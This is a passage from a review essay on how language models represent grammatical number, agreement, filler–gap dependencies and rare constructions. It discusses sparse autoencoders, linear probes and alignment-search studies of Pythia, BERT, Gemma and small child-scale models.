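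| noun, singular, plural | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| noun (set to the singular position), plural | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| noun (set to the plural position), singular | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |

The second dictionary uses the fewest active latents and has a latent for plural but none for singular, although the activations represent the two numbers symmetrically. Solinsky and Pakhomov used SAEs with a fixed number of active latents and no sparsity penalty, but the pressure is similar because a latent not used for number can be used for something else. Sparsity doesn't always favour having only a plural latent, because a dictionary with one latent for singular nouns and another for plural nouns would average only 1.0 active latents.

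The objection depends on latents being unable to take negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this restriction makes SAEs split a two-sided contrast into two latents or lose one side of it. Their alternative keeps the values furthest from zero, positive or negative. In one example, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They report better reconstructions than with ordinary SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead found worse reconstructions in both models it tested, though the dictionaries were more stable. Training such an SAE on Pythia would show whether the missing singular latents reappear as negative values of the plural ones.

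Solinsky and Pakhomov gave plural sentences a latent's singular value, and singular sentences its plural value. These changes move the activations equally far in opposite directions, so any difference in their effect on the verb comes from how the rest of the model responds. The change towards singular had about three times the effect of the change towards plural in Pythia, and about twice the effect in Gemma. This result is harder to explain by sparsity, and it supports a singular default in those models.

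In Llama, however, the main latent had a larger effect towards plural in all three kinds of sentence tested. The only remaining evidence for a privative plural in Llama is that it had three plural latents and only one singular latent, and sparsity alone could produce that imbalance.

### Number without a sparse autoencoder

Other methods don't have this bias. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, used a series of linear probes to find up to eight directions for subject number in BERT, then changed the activations h along them:

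h′ = h − α Σ λⱼbⱼ

Each b is one of the directions, and λ is the position of h along it. Setting α to 1 removes the number information, and setting it to 2 reflects h to the opposite side. The effect was strongest when α was 5, which reverses the position and makes it four times as large. BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before this change was made in layer 8. After the change, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. The change did not affect predictions for words other than nouns and verbs, so the directions seem specific to number.

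Reversing number in this way is consistent with either a binary or a privative feature, because the zero point is arbitrary. Setting α to 1 would be a better test. If singular is BERT's default, it should then predict singular verbs for every subject. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as for guessing, so the singular and plural subjects would need to be scored separately to distinguish a default from guessing.

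Two studies of an older recurrent network, an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, come closer to this test. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) divided each prediction into contributions from particular words and from the network's constants, the fixed numbers it adds whatever the input. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) switched off the network's units one at a time and found one that mattered for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. The table combines their results, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

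| Words before the verb | Full network | Constants only | Singular unit off | Plural unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | 99.8% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | 98.8% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 0.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 7.0% | – | 78.3% |

The constants almost always favour a singular verb, so the network has a singular default, which was found without an SAE. Jumelet and colleagues report that the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text as the singular forms, so the default isn't simply the more common verb form. But a form like "greet" also occurs in "to greet" and "I greet", so this count doesn't show that plural subjects were more common than singular ones. The default could still come from the frequency of singular subjects.

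The same network also has a unit for singular subjects, which looks like a second marked value, but in the table, switching it off matters only when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. This would happen if singular were the default, because the network would need the unit only when a plural noun could interfere. In at least one exception, accuracy without the singular unit fell from 98.7% to 82% for "The boy openly and deliberately", which has no other noun.

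The evidence for a default singular is strong for the LSTM and moderate for Pythia and Gemma. The evidence for a purely privative feature is much weaker, because the LSTM and Pythia also have components for singular. Evidence from English may not settle the question, since English has only singular and plural. Slovenian also has a dual, for exactly two. One of Harbour's binary features, [±augmented], has the same value for singular and dual and a different one for plural. A latent active on singular and dual nouns, but not on plural ones, would support his analysis and would be difficult to explain with a single privative [plural].

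### Is agreement one category?

In "these dogs bark", the determiner and the verb both match the plural noun, but they don't always match each other. Many British speakers accept "This committee have made themselves unpopular", with a singular determiner and a plural verb and pronoun, but not "these committee". The determiner follows the form of the noun, while the verb and the pronoun can follow its meaning. Greville Corbett's agreement hierarchy describes a similar general tendency across languages, in which agreement by meaning is least likely for determiners and adjectives and most likely for personal pronouns.

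Even subject-verb agreement may not be uniform. In *Number and person agreement with the subject*, den Dikken (2026) connects nouns like "committee" with the pronouns "they" and "you", and explains their behaviour with two syntactic relations, one for subjects before the verb and one for subjects after it. Other linguists use a single operation for all verb agreement, and some extend it to determiners and pronouns.

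*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looks for a common category of agreement in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It uses BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs of English sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the other has a small change that makes it ungrammatical, such as "this" for "these".

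Their units were individual positions in the activations after each layer, not latents. For each unit, they took the absolute value at the last token of every sentence and compared the grammatical and ungrammatical sets using Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the mean of a set, s² its variance and n the number of sentences. A unit scores highly if the difference between the sets is large relative to the variation within them. For each phenomenon, the researchers kept the top 1% of units, which is 768 of the 76,800 in GPT2-XL.

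Repeating the selection on separate halves of the sentences gave similar sets of units, with overlaps from 63% to 95% depending on the phenomenon. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena in any model. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma-3-4B, was selected for 52. The table shows the average overlaps involving agreement.

| Sets of units compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Different determiner–noun phenomena | 69% |
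| Different subject–verb phenomena | 40% |
| Different anaphor phenomena ("themselves", "herself") | 23% |
| One kind of agreement with another | 15–23% |
| Agreement with sentences in which one word was replaced by an odd one | 13% |
| Agreement with other grammatical phenomena | 6–8% |
| Two random sets | 1% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models. Different kinds of agreement do share two to three times as many units with each other as with the rest of grammar, but the sentences with odd words, which contain no grammatical error, may be a more relevant comparison. They share 13% of their units with agreement, not far below the 15–23% that kinds of agreement share with each other. In both cases, the two sentences in a pair differ by a single word, whereas many other phenomena in BLiMP involve a change of structure. Some of the shared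 units might therefore respond to any unexpected word.

### Causes and cues

To test whether the models use these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the top 1% for each phenomenon to zero and checked how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma. When they replaced the values with an average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones, which means that much of the drop wasn't specific to the phenomenon.

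These experiments tested each phenomenon using only its own units. A stronger test for a common category of agreement would be to check whether removing the units for subject–verb agreement also damages determiner–noun and anaphor agreement, and damages them more than removing equally many units for other phenomena does. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that further interventions are needed to establish what the shared units contribute.

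Different features can also use the same units. In a model with four units, the directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) use the same two units but are perpendicular, so activation along one can change without affecting activation along the other. Two kinds of agreement could therefore overlap completely in this analysis and still have separate representations. Comparing directions, as Hao and Linzen did for number, would avoid this problem.

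The overlap might also come from number, since most English agreement involves it. A unit that simply responds to plurals would be active in both "these dogs" and the ungrammatical "this dogs", so it would not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences if plurals were equally common in both. It could be selected if plurals were more common in one set. A unit that responds to a clash between singular and plural would be selected even with balanced sentences. It would be useful for several kinds of number agreement without representing agreement in general.

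Gender helps to separate these possibilities. BLiMP has separate anaphor phenomena for number ("the girls hurt themselves") and gender ("the girl hurt herself"). Number alone is unlikely to explain their 23% overlap in the table. But both involve reflexive pronouns, so the shared units could be for those pronouns. The overlap between anaphor gender and subject–verb number would be more informative, because these phenomena share neither a grammatical property nor a kind of word, but the averages for whole categories don't show it.

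Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested Gemma on Russian and Chinese. Russian adjectives agree with nouns in number, gender and case, and these kinds of agreement shared clearly more units with each other than with phenomena in other categories. Number alone can't explain this overlap, though the units might be specific to adjective endings. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, but numerals need a classifier that suits the noun, such as "zhī" for dogs and "zhāng" for sheets of paper. If Gemma had a category for any two words that must match, classifiers should belong to it. In the Chinese results, number agreement in pronouns stood out most from other phenomena, while some other kinds of agreement showed no clear difference.

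The overlap between English and Russian agreement units was 10%, and between English and Chinese only 2%. In a larger comparison, Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the overlap for subject–verb number agreement in 57 languages and found that it increased with the languages' syntactic similarity. But similar languages are often related and also share words, endings and sometimes a script. Serbo-Croatian and Czech, which had the highest overlap (72%) in a wider set of 90 languages, are related and share all three. Because the comparison covered only one kind of agreement, it can't show whether subject–verb, determiner–noun and anaphor agreement form one category in any of those languages.

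## Questions, relative clauses and other filler–gap constructions

In "the man liked him", the object follows the verb. In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows the verb, but English speakers still understand "who" as the person he liked. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The relation between them is a filler–gap dependency, and it affects which words can come next:

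- I know who the man liked. (Adding "him" would make this ungrammatical.)
- I know that the man liked him. (Leaving out "him" would make this ungrammatical.)

Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked") also have gaps. UD labels "who" as the object of "liked", but it has no label for the gap or for filler–gap constructions as a group. A model feature for gaps in general would match a category that linguists recognize but UD doesn't label, if these constructions do form a single category.

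Noam Chomsky argued in *On Wh-Movement* (1977) that a single operation, which moves a phrase to the front of a clause, produces questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalization ("this book, I liked"). His evidence was that in all of them the gap can be more than one clause away from the filler, as in "who did she say that the man liked?", and that the same environments block all of them. For example, "who did she hear the rumour that the man liked?" is unacceptable, and so is the corresponding cleft.

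Other linguists stress the differences between questions and relative clauses. Main-clause questions put an auxiliary before the subject ("who did the man like?"), but relative clauses don't. "What" can begin a question but not a standard relative clause, so "the chair what he built" is nonstandard. Ivan Sag, in *English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2010), treated the two as separate constructions that inherit some properties from a general one. Anne Abeillé and colleagues reported in 2020 that a gap inside a subject is more acceptable in relative clauses than in questions, and attributed this to their different discourse functions.

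### Learning a direction for gaps

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked in three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, for a mechanism shared by seven constructions. Each construction has a matching sentence with no gap. The expected next word is in brackets, and the counts come from a treebank of 16,622 English sentences.

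| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308 for both kinds |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | 308 for both kinds |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
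| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a direction from examples like these. The model processes a base sentence and a source sentence, which produce activations b and s at the same layer and position. The intervention then replaces b with

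b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

where a is a direction of length 1, and s·a is the position of s along it. Suppose a is (0.6, 0.8), b is (1, 0) and s is (2, 3). The positions along a are 0.6 for b and 3.6 for s, so the intervention adds 3 times a and gives (2.8, 2.4). The result has the source's position along a and keeps the base's position in the perpendicular direction.

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the direction a, so that after the intervention the model predicts the source's next word. For embedded questions, "I know that the man liked" should then continue with a full stop instead of "him". Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each layer and each position from the filler onwards.

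They tested transfer to clefts by applying the direction learned from questions to "It was clear that the man liked". If the direction represents gaps in general, the intervention should make a full stop more likely here too. They measured this with the log odds-ratio from *CausalGym*, where zero means no effect. They reported the highest score over all layers, which tends to exaggerate small effects, so comparisons with the controls matter more than the scores.

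The first control was subject–verb agreement, as in "the boy that the man liked is" and "the boys that the man liked are". Both sentences have a gap, so a direction for gaps should have little effect on the verb. The second control compared verbs with and without objects, such as "liked" and "ran", to check whether a direction just makes a full stop more likely than a pronoun. This control is informative only at the verb, because the earlier words don't show whether an object will follow.

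### Transfer and animacy

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on all the constructions except one, with fillers that were either all animate ("who") or all inanimate ("what"). Their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average scores:

| Test sentences | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction seen in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
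| Construction seen in training, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

All four kinds of test sentence scored significantly higher than both controls at every position. At the verb, switching to a new construction lowers the score by less than 1 point, but changing animacy lowers it by more than 4. The direction therefore transfers better from questions to clefts than from "who" to "what". The transfer between constructions fits Chomsky's view, but his theory doesn't explain the larger drop from changing animacy.

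The effect may come from the particular words used rather than from animacy. The animate sentences often have "who" as the filler, a verb like "liked" and a gap where "him" would go, while the inanimate ones have "what", "built" and "it". Comparing "which boy the man saw" with "which chair the man saw" would vary animacy while keeping the question word and the verb the same.

### Sources, sinks and frequency

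Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time and tested each on all the others. They call a construction a source if its direction works well on other constructions, and a sink if other constructions' directions work well on it. Rarer constructions tended to be stronger sinks, and pseudo-clefts were among the strongest. Frequent constructions tended to be stronger sources, but this relationship was weak. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that frequent constructions appear often enough in training for the model to develop robust mechanisms, which it then reuses for rare ones.

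Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction but a weak source, and topicalization is one of the rarest but a weak sink. The proposed explanation is that both differ too much from the other constructions. This has some support, since transfer was stronger between constructions that shared properties such as the type of filler. Topicalization may also have been a weak sink because its template has no comma after the filler, so "Actually, the boy the man liked" could also be the start of "Actually, the boy the man liked was late", which contains a relative clause. The link with frequency is only suggestive, since there are just seven constructions and two of them are exceptions.

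*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) offers better evidence that frequency matters, because it compares stages of training. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while scores for the much rarer pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. This shows that the model learns frequent constructions sooner, but it doesn't show that the model builds the rare ones from them.

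### Gaps in another clause

In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler and the gap are in different clauses. Boguraev and colleagues tested directions from single-clause sentences on sentences like this one. The directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse", where a model that reads from left to right can't yet tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Their effect dropped at "said", stayed low at the second "the", and rose clearly above the controls again at "liked". Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer across clauses is weak.

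At the verb of a single-clause sentence, the direction is trained to predict a full stop, so it may represent "the gap comes next" rather than "a filler has not yet been matched with its gap". Only the second is true at "said", which would explain the drop there. The low score at the second "the" is harder to explain, because the filler is still unmatched there, just as it was at the first "the". But the first "the" comes straight after "who", so the direction learned there may partly reflect the previous word.

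### Are animacy and frequency overlooked?

Boguraev and colleagues describe frequency, the type of filler and the surrounding context as overlooked factors that "could motivate changes to standard linguistic theory", but psycholinguists have studied such factors for decades. Martin Pickering and Holly Branigan reported in *The Representation of Verbs* (1998) that people tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just produced, and do so more when the verb is the same. Psycholinguists call this increase the lexical boost. Boguraev and colleagues use the same term for the effect of animacy, though the human experiments repeated a particular word rather than a general property such as animacy.

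Animacy also affects how people process gaps. Relative clauses with an object gap are usually harder to read than those with a subject gap. Willem Mak, Wietske Vonk and Herbert Schriefers found in *The Influence of Animacy on Relative Clause Processing* (2002) that this difference disappeared for Dutch readers when the object was inanimate. Few linguists concluded from this that animate and inanimate objects need different rules for relative clauses. A grammar defines which sentences are possible, and sentences that follow the same rule can differ in how easy they are to process.

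Animacy would change the theory only if it affected which gaps are possible, not just how strongly a direction transfers. Frequency already has a central role in usage-based theories such as Bybee's. The claim that particular constructions are the source of mechanisms used in others seems new, and psycholinguists could test it on people. If it holds for them, hearing questions should make pseudo-clefts easier to process more than the reverse.

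Boguraev and colleagues caution that the model may capture the human pattern only "noisily", in which case imperfect transfer is a fact about Pythia rather than English. They think it equally possible that people's categories are fuzzy too, and say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. The findings on animacy and frequency are therefore better treated as hypotheses for experiments on people than as reasons to revise a grammar.

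### A model trained on child-scale text

Pythia's training text is far larger than anything a child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the experiment on a small model from the BabyLM project, whose 100 million words of training text approximate what an English-speaking child encounters by about age 12. They compared main-clause questions, which children hear constantly, with topicalization, which they hardly ever hear. After one pass through the text, the average scores were:

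| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Directions transferred in both cases, but less well than within one construction. Matching animacy raised the scores again. Contrary to what Desai and Nair expected from the constructions' frequencies, directions transferred better from topicalization to questions than from questions to topicalization. Questions give higher scores in general, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. On questions, the topicalization direction scored 74% as high as the question direction, while on topicalization, the question direction scored 63% as high as the topicalization direction. Desai and Nair's appendix is inconsistent about whether the difference persists with further training. Either way, the result counts against a general rule that directions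 transfer better from common constructions to rare ones.

Scores were about 3 after 10 million words, which the project equates with the experience of a child aged two to five. They passed 8 only after about 50 million words. Children are sensitive to filler–gap dependencies by around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more text than children do, and that human learners need biases specific to language.

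The first conclusion is plausible, but the scores depend on how confident the model is about the next word, so they may not show when it learns the dependency. A model could represent a gap early and still score low because its predictions are uncertain. The second conclusion needs more evidence. This model learned from text alone, without the speech, objects and people that children learn from, so its slowness doesn't show which of these differences matters.

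### Criticism of alignment search

A method that searches for a direction with the right effect may create that effect instead of finding it. Alignment search had the top score in *CausalGym* but fell below linear probes after the correction for arbitrary pairings. Boguraev and colleagues chose it partly because of its high score, and their two controls don't make that correction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how such an effect can arise. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three units:

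units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output ignores the first unit, and the second is normally 0, so only the third carries the number to the output. If the input is 1 and we intervene with values from an input of 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The intervention appears to succeed completely, but it works by activating the second unit, which the network never normally uses.

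Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, in a task where the model must choose between two names. Intervening along a learned direction inside an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. In the residual stream, the corresponding figures were 140.7% and 127.5%, so little of that effect was illusory. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is reassuring because Boguraev and colleagues intervened there.

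Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the same test would reject even the toy network's third unit, which really does carry the number. With the part of that unit's direction that can't affect the output removed, changing 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Their own standard is to train on many examples and test on different ones. Potts co-wrote both this reply and the filler–gap study.

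Boguraev and colleagues kept their training and test sentences separate, but drew both from the same templates. Kumon and Yanaka set a harder test, with new vocabulary and new templates, and found that alignment search generalised poorly. Their main method, which needs no training, replaces the whole output of one component with that component's output from another sentence. It gave consistent results on both sets of sentences. Three attention heads stood out in all seven constructions and in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. These heads carry information from the filler to the verb.

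This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism, especially because the same method found none for words like "any", which need a context such as negation or a question. Still, two constructions can use the same attention head in different ways, just as two kinds of agreement can share units. The three heads may also do more than link fillers to gaps. Amplifying their output made the model better both at filler–gap sentences and at subject–verb agreement when other words separated the subject from the verb.

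Under causal abstraction, the theory behind alignment search, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) question this theory. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if researchers may relate the two with arbitrarily complex functions. With such functions, even Pythia models with random parameters perfectly matched an algorithm for choosing between names.

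The proof doesn't apply to the linear functions that alignment search uses. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear functions came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But using only linear functions assumes that models represent gaps linearly. If they don't, weak transfer between two clauses or two constructions could be due to a limitation of the method rather than a difference in the model.

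### Two kinds of "and"

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, added the missing correction by training a second direction for each original one, on the same sentences with the expected next words swapped, and subtracting its score. They applied this method to sentences with a gap after "and". "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" is odd. Across 25 models, how strongly the model predicted a gap correlated with people's ratings of such sentences at 0.54 to 0.80.

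In the three models they examined internally, the direction from ordinary embedded questions worked better on verb pairs for which the model expected a gap more strongly. This suggests that models use their general mechanism for gaps and block it to varying degrees. Boguraev and Mahowald then trained a direction to separate the good sentences from the bad ones, and checked where 100,000 short pieces of text fell along it in GPT-2. Phrases such as "crept up and stolen" and uses of "to" for a purpose were at one end, and "meat and bread", "or" and "nor" were at the other. They propose that the "and" in sentences that allow a gap links the parts of one event, while the other "and" only joins items.

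They present this as a new hypothesis but acknowledge that Andrew Kehler drew a similar distinction in 2002 between verb phrases that form a sequence and those that are merely parallel. The direction might instead respond only to a surface cue, the word before "and", which is usually a noun in their bad examples ("hates art and", "baked cookies and") and often a word like "down" or "back" in their good ones. Testing the phrase "went to the store and bought" would help decide between these explanations, because it allows a gap ("what she went to the store and bought") even though a noun comes before "and".

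## Constructions that models separate

Construction grammar covers common patterns, such as questions and relative clauses, and much rarer ones, such as "let alone" in "he can't walk, let alone run". Researchers have tested whether language models distinguish the rarer patterns from others that look similar. A construction pairs a form with a meaning, so a full test has to cover both. Models have often done well on the form and badly on the meaning.

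Nearly all these studies start from constructions linguists have already described. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, instead looked for constructions that models distinguish and linguists don't.

### Sorting by verb or by construction

In 2000, Giulia Bencini and Adele Goldberg gave 17 people 16 sentences on cards and asked them to sort the cards into four piles by meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four argument structure constructions, which are patterns that determine what participants a verb has:

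- Transitive: "Anita threw the hammer."
- Ditransitive: "Chris threw Linda the pencil."
- Caused motion: "Pat threw the keys onto the roof."
- Resultative: "Lyn threw the box apart."

People could sort the sentences by verb, putting all the "threw" sentences together, or by construction, putting all the ditransitives together. On average, their piles were closer to a sort by construction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, repeated the experiment with versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They generated 1,000 sets of 16 sentences, averaged the activations for each sentence and used a clustering program to sort each set into four groups. Then they counted how many sentences would have to change groups to produce a pure sort by verb or by construction. Only the version trained on the least text, one million tokens, came closer to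 a sort by verb. Similarly, Chinese beginners in English had sorted by verb and advanced learners by construction.

The four constructions also differ in length and number of nouns, so activations could group them by those differences alone. Li and colleagues' second experiment used nonsense sentences such as "She traded her the epicenter". They compared the activation of "traded" with the average activations of "gave", "made", "put" and "took", each close in meaning to one construction. For all four constructions, the activation was on average nearest to that of the verb with the matching meaning. With the rarer verbs "handed", "turned", "placed" and "removed", the matching verb was the nearest or second nearest.

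Li and colleagues acknowledge that this result might still not reflect meaning. By one estimate, 87% of uses of "give" have two objects, so the average activation of "gave" may include the information that two objects follow. "Traded" would then resemble "gave" for that reason alone.

### Recognising a form without using its meaning

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, tested form and meaning separately for the comparative correlative, the pattern of "the more, the merrier". For form, they trained linear probes to distinguish sentence beginnings such as "The harder the two cats fight" from "The harder two fight the cats", which has the same words but isn't a comparative correlative on its most likely reading. Probes on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa all did this easily in at least some layers, even with words not in the training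 examples.

In the test of meaning, the models had to fill a gap. One example begins with two comparative correlatives, the first linking "stronger" to "faster" and the second linking "weaker" to "slower". It then states that Terry is stronger than John, and the models had to complete "Terry will be ___ than John".

The researchers compared the probabilities of "faster" and "slower", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. RoBERTa-large was right 55.7% of the time and the largest DeBERTa 47.3%. BERT-large was right 36.9% of the time, but 67.2% when the first two sentences were swapped, because it favoured the most recent adjective. The base version of DeBERTa mostly preferred particular adjectives. When the researchers swapped two adjectives so that the other one became correct, it still chose the same adjective in 99.66% of cases.

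Weissweiler and colleagues also tried to correct for these biases by dividing each adjective's probability by its probability in a context without the useful information. They conclude that no model did clearly better than chance. That conclusion seems too strong for RoBERTa-large, which scored between 69% and 78% on three versions of the task with their best correction. Luck can't explain such scores over many thousands of test sentences, so the model probably made some use of the meaning.

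Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, chose sentences with the same surface form but different causal relations:

| Sentence | Causal relation |
|---|---|
| I was so happy that I cried | Happiness caused the crying |
| I was so happy that I was freed | Being freed caused the happiness |
| I was so certain that I saw you | Neither caused the other |

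The first sentence is a causal excess construction. Without "so", it becomes "I was happy that I cried", which means the crying was the reason for the happiness. The original sentence therefore doesn't entail the shortened one, whereas the other two sentences entail theirs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 gave the right answer for under 10% of the causal excess sentences and about 90% of the others. They answered "entailment" nearly every time, so the 90% isn't evidence that they understood those sentences.

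### Learning a construction from related ones

"A beautiful five days" is odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked whether a model could learn this pattern without ever seeing it. They trained small models on 100 million words of text, once with all 2,448 examples they had detected and once without them. They then compared new examples with four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score for each version was

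score = (1 / length) × ln(p from the model / p from word frequencies alone)

A test item counted as correct only if the proper version had the highest score of the five. The models trained on the full text succeeded on about 70% of items, and those trained without any known examples still reached 47%. Both results are well above the 20% expected from random scores, since one of the five versions has to come first. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which wrongly treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. In another comparison, they replaced the examples with an order that isn't English, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text reached only 37% on the new order, even though the text contained it.

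When related patterns such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" were also removed from the training data, the models assigned lower probabilities to new examples of "a beautiful five days". Removing unrelated text didn't have the same effect, so the models had derived part of the pattern from more common ones. This makes it less clear whether the pattern is a separate construction, because Goldberg's original rule excludes patterns that follow from others. Misra and Mahowald accept that their results also fit theories that derive rare structures from common ones.

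### Constructions in word predictions

The failures on Zhou and colleagues' sentences came from questions put to the models. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, returned to the same sentences with RoBERTa, a weaker model than GPT-4, and looked only at its predictions for hidden words. They used two measures. Global affinity is the probability that the model gives to the actual word when it is hidden. Local affinity measures how much that prediction depends on another word:

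a(i, j) = JSD(prediction for word i with i hidden, prediction for word i with i and j hidden)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical predictions and increases as they differ.

The word "so" is obligatory in the causal excess construction, while "very" would also fit in the other two types. The global affinity of "so" should therefore be high only in causal excess sentences. A cut-off of 0.78 classified 272 of 277 sentences (98.2%) correctly. That score counts six of 11 apparent errors as correct because the researchers judged them to be faults in the dataset. They checked only the errors, so the corrections could only raise the score, which would otherwise have been about 96%.

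This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings. A model can predict that "so" is obligatory, which is a fact about form, without being able to identify what caused what. Rozner and colleagues offer some evidence about causes from 31 sentences such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". In every one, "so" had the strongest affinity with the "that" introducing the result. But in this example the result comes second, and a grammar that allows "excited" only one "that" clause would also connect "so" with the second "that".

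They also found that RoBERTa often predicts the second noun in phrases like "day after day", even with nouns it is unlikely to have seen in this pattern. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) report that probes on BERT distinguish this pattern from lookalikes and from versions with the words in the wrong order.

Two words can have high affinity without forming a construction. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" and "hammer" have high affinity because of their meanings, not because of a grammatical pattern. The words in a real construction can also have low affinity. For example, RoBERTa gives the band name "Green Day" a low probability until a word like "band" appears in the sentence. A program that collected high-affinity word pairs would therefore list many false constructions and miss some real ones.

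RoBERTa's training text had about 30 billion words, far more than a child hears. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, ran the same tests on eight models trained on 10 or 100 million words. The table shows the best model for each amount of training text. AUC again measures how well a score separates two types, and guessing scores 50%.

| Test | 10 million words | 100 million words | RoBERTa |
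|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess against the other two types (AUC) | 85.2% | 93.5% | 99.4% |
| Average probability of "let" and "alone" | 45.3%, 53.2% | 94.7%, 94.2% | 98.5%, 99.6% |
| Average probability of "much" and "less" | 5.9%, 2.6% | 62.3%, 52.2% | 93.5%, 99.1% |
| Average probability of the nouns in "noun upon noun" | 17.7% | 81.3% | 94.4% |
| Figurative against literal use of idioms (AUC) | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.2% |

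The nouns in the fourth row came from phrases that don't appear in the 100-million-word model's training text, so that model can't have memorised those phrases. The construction "much less", as in "he can't walk, much less run", was harder than "let alone", although the words "much less" appear more often in the training text (765 times against 439). Only about 100 of the 765 were the construction, and the rest were phrases like "worked much less than Mary".

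### When models learn the meaning

Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) found in *Unpacking Let Alone* that models trained on a child-sized amount of text had learned the form of "let alone" but not its meaning. Their earlier test sentences may partly explain this result. For example, nothing in "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate" suggests a scale on which to place the two crates.

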